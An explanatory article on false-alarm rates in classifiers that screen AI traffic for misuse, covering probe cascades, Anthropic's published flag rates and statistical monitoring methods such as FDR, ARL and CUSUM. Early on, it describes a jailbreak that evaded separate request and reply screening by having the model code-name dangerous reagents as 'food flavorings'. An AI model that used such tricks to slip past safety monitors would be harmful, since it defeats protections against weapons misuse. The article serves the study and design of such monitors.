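# False alarms over the life of a deployment: thresholds and alarm budgets in screening AI traffic for misuse

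## How AI companies screen traffic for misuse

Misuse screening automatically checks requests to an AI model, and the model's replies, for signs that someone is trying to use it to cause harm. Companies that run large language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, screen traffic because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work well enough on its own. People find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past this training, so the companies add separate detectors. The systems with the best public documentation cover a few kinds of severe harm, mainly from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

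Any misuse detector misses some misuse and also flags some people who have done nothing wrong. At a rate of one false alarm in ten thousand requests, a service that handles billions of requests a day would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms daily for as long as it runs. Statisticians faced the same problem in factory quality control and in large batches of scientific tests, and they developed ways to limit false alarms over a whole period of monitoring instead of one test at a time. Whether those methods suit AI traffic depends on how the screening works and on what the companies' published error rates measure.

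### One request through the cascade

A user's request and the model's reply together make one interaction, and a screening system works better when it reads them together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an older Anthropic system that examined requests and replies separately. Attackers got past it by telling the model to refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", which made the reply look innocent unless it was read alongside the request that set up the code.

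While the model writes its reply, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small formula that uses these numbers to score how likely the interaction is to be harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score. Engineers find the weights beforehand from labeled examples. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation, and a company can use it to score every interaction. For one of Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate model over the same token.

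If the probe's score passes a threshold, the interaction goes to a second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system then bases its final decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% probe and 45% second classifier. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing and the user never notices it, so engineers can set the first threshold low, even if many harmless questions about pesticides then go to the second stage.

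An alarm is the decision to act because a score crossed a threshold. Here the action is to refuse the request or cut the reply off partway, and it has to happen at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to break the prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers. During the contest, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the content, and one entry looked like a complete break of the system until the team found the bug.

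Refusal is the mildest response. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the first paper, Anthropic also raised the possibility of monitoring users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigating them more closely. Investigations take up human reviewers' scarce time and can end in action against the account. The pesticide user would be annoyed by a mistaken refusal, but could lose a working tool if a false alarm led to action against the account.

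Other companies build the cascade a little differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for detecting cyberattacks in which the probe has two thresholds. A score below the lower one clears the request, a score above the upper one raises an alarm, and only requests that score in between go to a larger model. In the paper's tests, the cascade called the larger model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the larger model did alone. Google has since put such probes into production for Gemini. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first uses a fast model to check whether the content concerns biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only if it does.

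*OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, lists a product named Private Intelligence that performs safety review without storing the content. Few technical details are available so far. If the provider keeps nothing, a human reviewer has no transcript to consult after an alarm, and the decision has to depend more on the automatic score.

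Anthropic's classifiers update their score throughout a reply and stop it the first time the score crosses the threshold, so a stray high score is more likely to stop a long reply than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's output over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token cannot stop a whole reply. Kramár and colleagues found a related problem with one common probe design, which raised too many alarms on long inputs. The chance of a false alarm therefore accumulates within a single interaction as well as across a day's traffic.

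### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score is only a number, higher for interactions that look more like misuse. The threshold is the value at which the company chooses to act. Suppose a service handles 10,000 interactions, 10 of them misuse, and its classifier sorts them like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

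The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of misuse that raises an alarm, 9 in 10. The false-positive rate is the share of benign interactions that raise an alarm, 100 in 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 9 in 109, or about 8%. Precision is low even though the classifier works reasonably well, because benign interactions outnumber misuse by about a thousand to one, so false alarms on even 1% of them far outnumber the correct alarms.

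Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more misuse through. With a higher threshold, the same classifier might raise only 10 false alarms but catch only 7 of the 10 misuse cases, which would increase precision to 7 in 17, or 41%. Sharma and colleagues went to the opposite extreme with the prototype that Anthropic gave its contestants. They favoured robustness so heavily that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unviable as a commercial product.

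For the improved version, they first set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5% false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and another allowed at most 5% extra on OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse without good reason. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Either way, the company sets a rate per item rather than a limit on the total number of false alarms over a month or a year.

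Statistical methods usually use a p-value instead of a raw score. The p-value of an interaction is the chance that a benign interaction would score at least as high. If 20 of the 9,990 benign interactions in the example score 0.98 or more, then an interaction with a score of 0.98 has a p-value of about 0.2%. Setting a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate means raising an alarm when the p-value is 1% or less. Converting scores to p-values lets methods from other fields apply to classifiers whose scores have no natural unit.

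A p-value describes how benign traffic behaves and doesn't account for how rare misuse is, so it is not the chance that an interaction is innocent. Every alarm in the table has a p-value of 1% or less, yet 92% of those alarms are false. To compute a p-value, a company also needs a good sample of benign traffic, which it can only approximate.

### What Anthropic's production figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system as a shadow deployment on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system scores live traffic, normally without acting on it. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%).

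Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announced an 87% drop. The two numbers measure different things. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai and compared how often the model refused with and without the classifiers. The difference was 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted at the time that it was not statistically significant. So 0.38% was an increase over the model's own refusals, although Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate. It was also measured per conversation, while the 0.05% is measured per query, and a conversation with many queries has many chances to trigger a classifier.

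The two systems screened for different harms. The 0.38% figure comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that with rules covering all CBRN weapons, the same improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Compared with that rate, the new system's gain would be larger than advertised. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, also for CBRN weapons, refused only 0.073% of production queries. This is probably the fairest baseline, since one team measured both systems on production queries, though with different Claude models. Against this baseline, the new system's refusal rate was about a third lower.

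Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036% of queries, less than the final one. The final system's clearer gains are in computing and resistance to attack. It needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the rebuilt older system needed, and attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Those contests are the best public evidence of detection, but they measure how hard it is for paid experts to break the system, not the share of real misuse it catches.

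In the same experiments, thresholds set on one body of traffic produced different refusal rates on another. The team set both the older design and its first replacement to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the replacement refused 0.038%.

There remains the word "harmless". Anthropic describes both the 0.38% and the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. Both figures come from ordinary production traffic, though, which presumably includes some real misuse. What the shadow deployment yielded is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags, and a flag rate mixes correct alarms with false ones:

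flag rate = (base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The published flag rate alone does not determine the three unknowns on the right. Suppose that 10 queries in every million are misuse and the system catches 9 of them. Of its 500 flags per million queries, 491 are then false, so the false-positive rate is 0.049% and precision is under 2%. If instead 400 queries in every million are misuse and the system catches 360, only 140 flags are false, the false-positive rate is 0.014%, and precision is 72%. The flag rate is 0.05% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the flagged queries and judge whether they are misuse. Cunningham and colleagues do not report doing this.

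The flag rate is still a useful upper bound on the false-positive rate, as long as the classifier flags misuse more readily than it flags traffic in general. Where misuse is very rare, the two rates are nearly equal, so Anthropic's wording may well be close to the truth. But the approximation was safer in 2025 than it is now. Among 5,000 random conversations, one would expect few or no attempts at chemical weapons, so almost any extra refusal was a mistake. As the flag rate falls towards the base rate of misuse, correct alarms can make up a growing share of all flags.

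### How much traffic there is

The most recent public message total for a large AI service appears to date from mid-2025. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly 29,000 a second, and that the service had over 700 million weekly users. The usage figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, include shares and rankings of messages but no total.

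The volume has almost certainly grown. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). At the 2025 rate per user, they would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. That rate may have risen too, since OpenAI found in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. An outside estimate is of the same order of magnitude. The analytics firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That is about 2 billion sessions a day, and one session can include many messages.

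Even at the old figure of 2.5 billion interactions a day, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 1.25 million alarms daily, and an escalation rate of 5.5% would send about 137 million interactions to the second stage. These estimates apply Anthropic's rates to OpenAI's volume, so they indicate the scale involved rather than either company's actual numbers.

Message counts also leave out much of what a screening system has to read, because people type a shrinking share of the traffic. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models, software agents accounted for 79% of tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent often calls a model many times to finish one task. If a provider screens every call, one person's request that takes a hundred calls creates a hundred opportunities for a false alarm.

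## What a fixed false-positive rate does over a long deployment

The worked deployment is a hypothetical service that handles 100 million interactions a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. Its classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of the benign interactions. That false-positive rate is an assumption, about equal to the flag rate that Anthropic reported for live traffic.

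People often complain that a false-positive rate like this fails over a long deployment. They may mean that at least one false alarm is bound to happen, that false alarms accumulate, or that most alarms are false. All three are true of the worked deployment, but they have different causes, and the low share of correct alarms does not depend on how long the deployment runs.

### Some false alarm is certain

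Let a be the false-positive rate. A benign interaction gets through without a false alarm with probability 1 − a. If interactions are independent of each other, two in a row get through with probability (1 − a)², and n in a row with probability (1 − a)^n. In every other case there is at least one false alarm, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^n

With a = 0.0005, this chance reaches 50% after 1,386 benign interactions and 95% after 5,990. The worked deployment handles about 1,157 interactions a second, so it passes those points after roughly 1.2 and 5.2 seconds.

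A lower false-positive rate only delays the first false alarm. At one in a billion, the service would expect a false alarm every ten days and have a 95% chance of at least one within a month. Real interactions are not independent, since one person may send the same awkward request fifty times. This dependence changes how fast the chance of a false alarm rises, but only a very unusual kind would stop it from approaching 100%.

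The certainty of at least one false alarm is a weak objection to a fixed threshold, since a company that wrongly refuses three harmless requests a year has little reason to mind it. The objection is stronger where a single alarm stops everything. In *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, Gandy and Lau (2012) point out that a factory may suspend production and reset a machine after an alarm, whereas a hospital under suspicion goes on treating patients. An AI service is more like the hospital, because it goes on answering everyone else after it refuses one request.

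### The count grows with the traffic

The expected number of false alarms among n benign interactions is n × a. This holds even if the false alarms are not independent, because expected values add either way. In the worked deployment, 99,999,000 benign interactions a day at a false-positive rate of 0.0005 produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, or about 18 million a year.

The total number of false alarms grows without limit, but at a constant rate, so the load on day 1,000 is the same as on day one. The daily figure of 50,000 matters more if an alarm only causes a request to be refused, but the running total matters more if each alarm leaves a permanent mark on an account, because marks from the first year are still there in the third.

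| Time since launch | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected false alarms | Expected correct alarms | False share of expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 44% | 0.58 | 0.01 | 98.2% |
| 10 seconds | 99.7% | 5.8 | 0.1 | 98.2% |
| 1 day | about 100% | 50,000 | 900 | 98.2% |
| 1 year | about 100% | 18 million | 328,500 | 98.2% |

*A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (Li, 2017) uses a measure that fits this straight-line growth, the per-comparison error rate, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the number of tests. The rate over a whole period is the average of the rates at each step, so a company that holds it to 0.0005 at every step also holds it to 0.0005 over the lifetime of the service. Li chose this measure for the second stage of the procedure partly for that reason. A fixed false-positive rate therefore limits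 false alarms as a share of everything screened over a long deployment, but it does not limit the share of alarms that are false.

### Most alarms are false from the first day

On an average day the worked deployment raises 900 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones. Its precision is 900 in 50,900, or about 1.8%. After T days the expected totals are 900 × T correct alarms and 50,000 × T false ones, and the T cancels when one divides. In terms of rates:

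precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × a)

This formula does not contain n. In the first seconds, the observed share of alarms that are correct can vary widely by chance, since one correct alarm among three would make it 33%. As alarms accumulate, the share settles near 1.8% and stays there as long as the mix of traffic and the classifier's error rates do not change.

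At a fixed threshold, precision falls when benign traffic grows faster than misuse. If benign traffic grew tenfold while misuse stayed at 1,000 a day, the same threshold would raise 500,000 false alarms a day and precision would drop to about 0.18%. The ratio of benign traffic to misuse has more time to change in a long deployment, which is probably why people blame the deployment's length for the drop in precision.

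The base-rate argument entered computer security through intrusion detection, the automatic search of a computer system's activity for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the usefulness of such systems. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, an approach Axelsson credited to earlier work by Matthews. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of the worked deployment.

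Even if the detector at this site caught every break-in, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave only about 2% of its alarms real. Raising that share to 66% would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. When Axelsson kept the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 and lowered the detection rate from 100% to 70%, the share of real alarms fell only to about 58%.

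The same example also shows that low precision can be a problem even when the number of alarms is manageable. Axelsson grouped the log records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms daily. A security officer could conceivably check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected the officer to soon stop looking because at most two of them would be real. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and steel mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm when half of its alerts are false, though Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

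Axelsson's advice was to compare the false-alarm rate with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. A rate of 0.0005 looks tiny next to 1, but the misuse that the worked deployment catches is only 0.000009 of its traffic. For half of all alarms to be correct, false alarms must be as rare as correct ones:

a = (base rate × detection rate) / (1 − base rate) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / 0.99999 ≈ 0.000009

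That is nine false alarms per million benign interactions, or 900 a day, and it is about 56 times stricter than the original rate.

The classifier would almost certainly catch fewer cases at the stricter threshold than the 900 assumed in the calculation. To estimate the loss, suppose that benign and misuse scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the misuse curve shifted far enough to the right that 90% of misuse lies above the original threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.000009, the classifier would then catch about 612 cases a day, and precision would be 40%. To reach 50%, the company would have to lower the false-positive rate to about 0.0000057, where the classifier would catch roughly 570 cases a day and raise 570 false alarms. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

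Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on how the alarm is used. In the worked deployment, an alarm raises the chance that an interaction is misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 57. That is very useful for choosing which interactions a second model should read, but nowhere near enough to justify closing an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem. Acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are a small proportion of users, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

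### Control at each step and control over a lifetime

A company could try to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Statisticians who monitor many data streams at once, such as death rates across hospitals, often do this by limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected value of that share, counted as zero when there are no alarms. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts a batch of N p-values from smallest to largest and gives the p-value in position i a limit of i/N times the target FDR. It then finds the last p-value that does not exceed its limit and raises an alarm on that one and every smaller one.

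In stream monitoring, a new batch arrives at every time step, and researchers commonly applied the method separately to each batch. Many assumed that if the FDR stays below 5% at every step, it also does so over any longer period. Li showed that this does not follow, and cited 2008 work by Grigg and Spiegelhalter as an example of the mistake.

Li's argument needs two definitions. Let R be the number of alarms at one step and V the number of those that are false, with a subscript for the step. The point-wise FDR describes one step t, and the global FDR describes all steps up to T:

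point-wise FDR at t = expected value of V_t / max(R_t, 1)

global FDR up to T = expected value of (V_1 + … + V_T) / max(R_1 + … + R_T, 1)

The "max" only prevents division by zero. Under the global null, nothing is ever wrong, so every alarm is false and each ratio is one if there has been an alarm and zero otherwise. The point-wise FDR is then the chance of an alarm at that step, and the global FDR is the chance of an alarm at any step so far. If the steps are independent and each has a 5% chance of an alarm, the global FDR is 51% after 14 steps and 99% after 90, even though every step meets its 5% limit. These figures come from the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − a)^n, with n counting steps instead of interactions.

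Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) proved in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that the worst-case false discovery rate (FDR) is one for any procedure with a finite average run length, which is the expected wait until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. If nothing is wrong in any stream and someone stops at the first alarm, everything in the report is false, whether the wait averages 100 observations or 10,000. They note that controlling the FDR at each fixed time is a different requirement and does not remove this problem, because the alarm itself determines when the person reads the report.

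New misuse arrives every day in the worked deployment, so the global null does not hold. If each interaction is an independent draw from the same mix, the expected share of alarms that are false is 98.2% for any nonzero number of alarms. The global FDR is therefore 98.2% multiplied by the chance that at least one alarm has occurred. It starts near zero, climbs to about 98% within ten seconds, and then stays level.

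The gap between the global FDR of 98.2% and the point-wise FDR depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one interaction, the point-wise FDR is the chance that the interaction raises a false alarm, which is 0.05%. If a step is a whole day, the point-wise FDR is also 98.2%. The figure for single interactions is so low because a step with no alarms counts as zero, and almost every interaction raises no alarm, which pulls the average down.

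Li's simulations fit this explanation. Across 100 data streams, an earlier monitoring method by Li and Tsung had a point-wise FDR of about 4.9%, but its global FDR was 16% when one stream was abnormal. The global FDR rose to 24% when the abnormality was weaker, because the method took about twice as long to find it, leaving more time for false alarms. It was about 5% with 20 abnormal streams and about 3% with 50. The old belief was therefore roughly right for systems with many real problems but wrong for those with few. Gandy and Lau, whose method also covers many streams, had made the safer claim of control only "pointwise in time".

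Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system for regulating English hospitals that could in principle scan around 200,000 charts of patient deaths at a time. They preferred a false discovery rate (FDR) procedure, but its threshold moves with the data, which they found hard to justify to a general audience. In their experience, keeping false positives below 10% of signals usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so that became the system's fixed threshold.

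The same p-value threshold in the worked deployment would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all 1,000 cases of misuse, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A fixed threshold can replace an FDR target only while the mix of traffic resembles the one its designers assumed.

### Dividing the level by the number of steps

Li also gives a way to guarantee a limit on the global FDR. The overall share of false alarms is a weighted average of the shares at the separate steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The largest, in turn, cannot exceed their sum. Taking expected values gives

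global FDR up to T ≤ point-wise FDR at step 1 + … + point-wise FDR at step T

If every point-wise FDR is at most α/T, the sum is at most α, and so is the global FDR. Statisticians call this division a Bonferroni correction. It is easy to apply and doesn't require knowing the base rate, but Li describes it as "extremely conservative" when T is large.

The worked deployment has 100 million interactions a day, so T is enormous if each interaction is a step. Holding the global FDR to 5% for a single day then requires a false-positive rate of 0.05 divided by 100 million, or 5 in 10 billion. Holding it there for a year requires a rate of about 1.4 in a trillion. The table compares the thresholds that give these rates with fixed ones chosen for their precision, using the same two bell curves as before.

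| Threshold | False-positive rate | Misuse caught per day, out of 1,000 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0005 | 900 | 50,000 |
| Fixed, for 50% precision | 0.0000057 | 570 | 570 |
| Fixed, for 95% precision | 0.00000015 | 290 | 15 |
| 5% divided over one day | 0.0000000005 | 62 | 0.05 |
| 5% divided over one year | 0.0000000000014 | 8 | 0.00014 |

A fixed threshold at which 5% of alarms are false would catch about 290 cases a day. The divided level also has a 5% target, but it would catch 62 if the division covers a day and 8 if it covers a year. Other score distributions would change these numbers but not their ranking.

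The correction loses so many detections because its bound has to hold even under the global null, where there is no misuse at all. In that case a single false alarm makes the record 100% false, so keeping the global FDR at 5% requires a 95% chance of no alarms. A deployment with real misuse doesn't need such a strict limit. Alongside 62 correct alarms a day, the service could raise three false ones and still have fewer than 5% of its alarms false, but the divided level allows only one false alarm every twenty days. A company that used this correction would give up most of its detections to guard against the global null, which it has good reason to think does not describe its traffic.

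Such a threshold is also hard to check in practice. At a false-positive rate of 5 in 10 billion, a company would need a sample of about two billion benign interactions to expect even one to score above the threshold. With a smaller sample, it would have to guess where to set the threshold from the distribution of lower scores.

The correction also requires the company to know T in advance, and most services have no planned end date. The company can instead give each step a smaller share than the last, so that the total never exceeds α however long the service runs. Budget rules also return some of the allowance after an alarm. Li wrote in 2017 that proper control of the global FDR in stream monitoring was still an open problem. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that have since achieved it, using thresholds that rise as monitoring goes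 on. These methods are slow to detect late changes because the threshold is already high by then. In a misuse screen of this design, an attack that began in the third year would be harder to catch than the same attack in the first week.

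## Average run length: the expected wait for a false alarm

Engineers in factory quality control accepted long ago that a chart which runs for ever will eventually raise a false alarm. Instead of trying to prevent it, they set a target for how long it should take on average. The in-control average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations up to the first alarm when nothing is wrong. "In control" is the factory term for a process that is running normally. If T is the time of the first alarm, and the subscript ∞ means that no change ever happens, then

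ARL = E_∞[T]

The oldest control charts, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, raise an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits. A misuse classifier with a fixed threshold works the same way, because each alarm depends only on the latest interaction's score.

For such a chart the ARL is easy to work out. Let a be the false-positive rate, and suppose the items are independent. The chart always uses up one item. With probability 1 − a that item raises no alarm, and the expected wait from then on is the same as it was at the start. So ARL = 1 + (1 − a) × ARL, which gives

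ARL = 1/a

The example deployment has a false-positive rate of 0.0005, so its ARL is 2,000 benign interactions, or about 1.7 seconds. An ARL of one day would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million. With the two bell curves from the previous section, the classifier would then catch about 149 of the 1,000 daily misuse cases, and with an ARL of one year it would catch about 24.

The formula also holds only if the false-positive rate stays the same regardless of what happened on earlier items. If the rate holds only on average at each step, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, an ARL of at least 1/(2a) + 1/2. The wait could halve, for example, if items depended on each other in an unusual way that made the first alarm equally likely to fall on any of the first 2,000. Each of those items would still have a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising it, but the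 average wait would be only 1,000.5 items.

### What an average leaves open

With a fixed threshold and independent items, the first false alarm will probably come before the ARL has elapsed. The chance of a false alarm within a fraction c of the ARL is about 1 − e^(−c), which is 9.5% for the first tenth of the ARL and 63% for the full ARL. If the ARL is 365 days, the first false alarm has an even chance of coming by day 253 and a 5% chance of taking more than three years.

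These percentages also apply approximately to more elaborate rules. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the run lengths of several standard rules come close to the same exponential distribution when the threshold is high. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a monitor for heart-attack patients that has an ARL of about 180 measurements. At that ARL, a patient whose potassium level never changes has a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60 measurements. Raising the threshold until the ARL was about 1,203 measurements reduced that chance to 5%.

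The definition of the ARL does not require the wait for a false alarm to be exponentially distributed, though, so a rule can meet an ARL target while raising many of its false alarms at the start. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a lottery that raises an alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7. Its ARL is 4, but half of all runs end in a false alarm at step 1.

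A less artificial rule in the same paper uses a loose threshold for the first observation and a stricter one afterwards. It has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation, about 0.9% on each later one, and an ARL of exactly 100. A company that used this rule to check each new account once a day would flag one in ten innocent new accounts on their first day and could still report an ARL of 100 days. But if bad accounts score one standard deviation higher from the start, the rule catches 39% of them on the first day, compared with 9% for a constant threshold with the same ARL. It is slower to detect later changes, though, with a worst-case average delay of 11.5 observations instead of 10.8.

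Recent work therefore also limits early false alarms. If the ARL target is b, the chance of a false alarm by step t must be at most t/b, which rules out both of Ramdas's examples. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) imposes a limit of this form so that a rule cannot get a short detection delay by raising alarms all the time. A company that sets an ARL target for new accounts should probably add such a limit, since a false alarm in the first week may lose the customer.

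### CUSUM: adding up weak evidence

A fixed threshold ignores a score just below it, even if the same account produces such a score every day for a month. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of weak evidence. It needs two distributions, f₀ for scores when nothing is wrong and f₁ for scores after a change. The evidence from one observation x is the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is positive when the score is more typical of a changed process. The total W then follows the rule

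W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + log[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)])

and the alarm comes when W exceeds a threshold b.

Suppose a company computes one risk score a day for an account. On ordinary days the score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and after someone steals the account it averages 1 with the same standard deviation. If both distributions are bell curves, the evidence from a day is the score minus 0.5.

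| Day | Score | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

With b = 3, the alarm comes on day 6. The ARL of a CUSUM rule is at least e^b, which is about 20 days here. A fixed daily threshold with an ARL of 20 days would be about 1.64, and none of the six scores reaches it.

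The floor at zero matters as much as the adding. Without it, two years of innocent use would build up a large negative total, and a thief could misuse the account for a long time before the total climbed back above zero. The floor prevents this buildup, so a theft in the third year takes about as long to detect as one in the first month.

The cost of accumulating evidence is detection delay, the wait between the change and the alarm. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, for long ARLs no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below

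log(ARL) / I

where I is the average evidence per observation after the change (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀). Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to this limit, and in 1986 Moustakides proved that no rule with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay, provided that the designer knows both distributions.

In the example I is 0.5, so an ARL of 365 days means a delay of about 12 days. Raising the ARL tenfold, to 3,650 days, adds fewer than 5 days. A fixed daily threshold on the same account is much slower, taking about 27 days on average to detect the theft at an ARL of 365 days and about 142 days at 3,650. CUSUM's advantage depends on the change lasting, since the evidence takes days to add up, and on the strength of the change. If the thief's scores averaged 0.5 instead of 1, each day would supply a quarter of the evidence, and the delay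 would grow from about 12 days to 47.

### Many accounts at once

When a company runs one monitor per account, each monitor's ARL gives the expected wait for a false alarm on that account alone. If K accounts have independent monitors with the same ARL, the first false alarm across the whole service comes about K times sooner. For example, if each monitor raises a false alarm once in ten years on average, a million accounts produce about 274 false alarms a day.

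Reducing false alarms to one a day across the service would require each monitor to have an ARL of a million days, or about 2,700 years. With CUSUM, this would raise the expected wait to detect the stolen account only from about 16 days to about 28, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 separate charts without an adjustment of this kind. Each chart had an ARL of at least 8,000 observations, and nothing changed during the 400 observations of each run. At least one chart raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs.

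An older way to handle many streams was to choose the ARL of the whole system and derive everything else from it. In Li and Tsung's one-stage method, the ARL determines the FDR level applied at each time step. For 100 streams, Li found by simulation that an ARL of 200 allows an FDR level of about 4.9%, but an ARL of 10,000 allows only 0.11%. A user who wanted few false alarms therefore had to be very strict about flagging streams as abnormal, even when something was plainly wrong.

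Li's two-stage procedure first tests whether anything is wrong, then finds which streams are affected. At each step it combines the CUSUM results from all the streams into one number. If that number is above a limit h, the procedure signals a problem and compares each stream's result with a second limit to locate it. The procedure uses simulation to set h for the chosen ARL, and then to set the single-stream limit for a chosen per-comparison error rate.

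The two-stage procedure helps most when many streams shift at once. With 50 of 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation and an ARL of 200, the one-stage method took about 41 observations to find them all. The two-stage procedure took about 24 if the user accepted a per-comparison error rate of 5%. When only one stream had shifted, the two-stage procedure was slightly slower, taking 54 observations compared with 50 for the one-stage method. Misuse is much closer to this one-stream case. An error rate of 5% per comparison would also be intolerable among a million accounts, since a single alarm could lead to as many as 50,000 false accusations.

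Li's procedure has a more basic problem in the worked deployment, where misuse occurs about a thousand times a day. The first stage tests whether any misuse is occurring, so it would signal almost permanently, and the per-stream limit would then work like an ordinary fixed threshold. The first stage becomes useful only if the company redefines "in control" to mean the usual level of misuse. An alarm would then mean that misuse is above that level, which is worth knowing but doesn't show which of today's requests are harmful.

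### Why a finite ARL conflicts with FDR control

Li's procedure controls the wait and the per-comparison error rate, but controlling these does not limit the share of alarms that are false. By the theorem of Dandapanthula and Ramdas mentioned in the previous section, no ARL, however long, can limit this share for anyone who reports at the first alarm.

If nothing is ever wrong, such a report contains only false alarms, so its FDR is one. The only other step in the proof is to show that the first alarm is certain to come. Any chance of waiting forever would make the average wait infinite, but the ARL is finite, so the alarm must come.

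To get the FDR below one, a rule must have some chance of never raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. Such a rule has an infinite ARL and is slow to catch changes that come late. *A lower bound on the arl to detection of a change* (1996) proved an inequality between the probability of a false alarm and the average wait for detection, and used it to derive a limit on how fast any rule can detect a change that comes after a long time.

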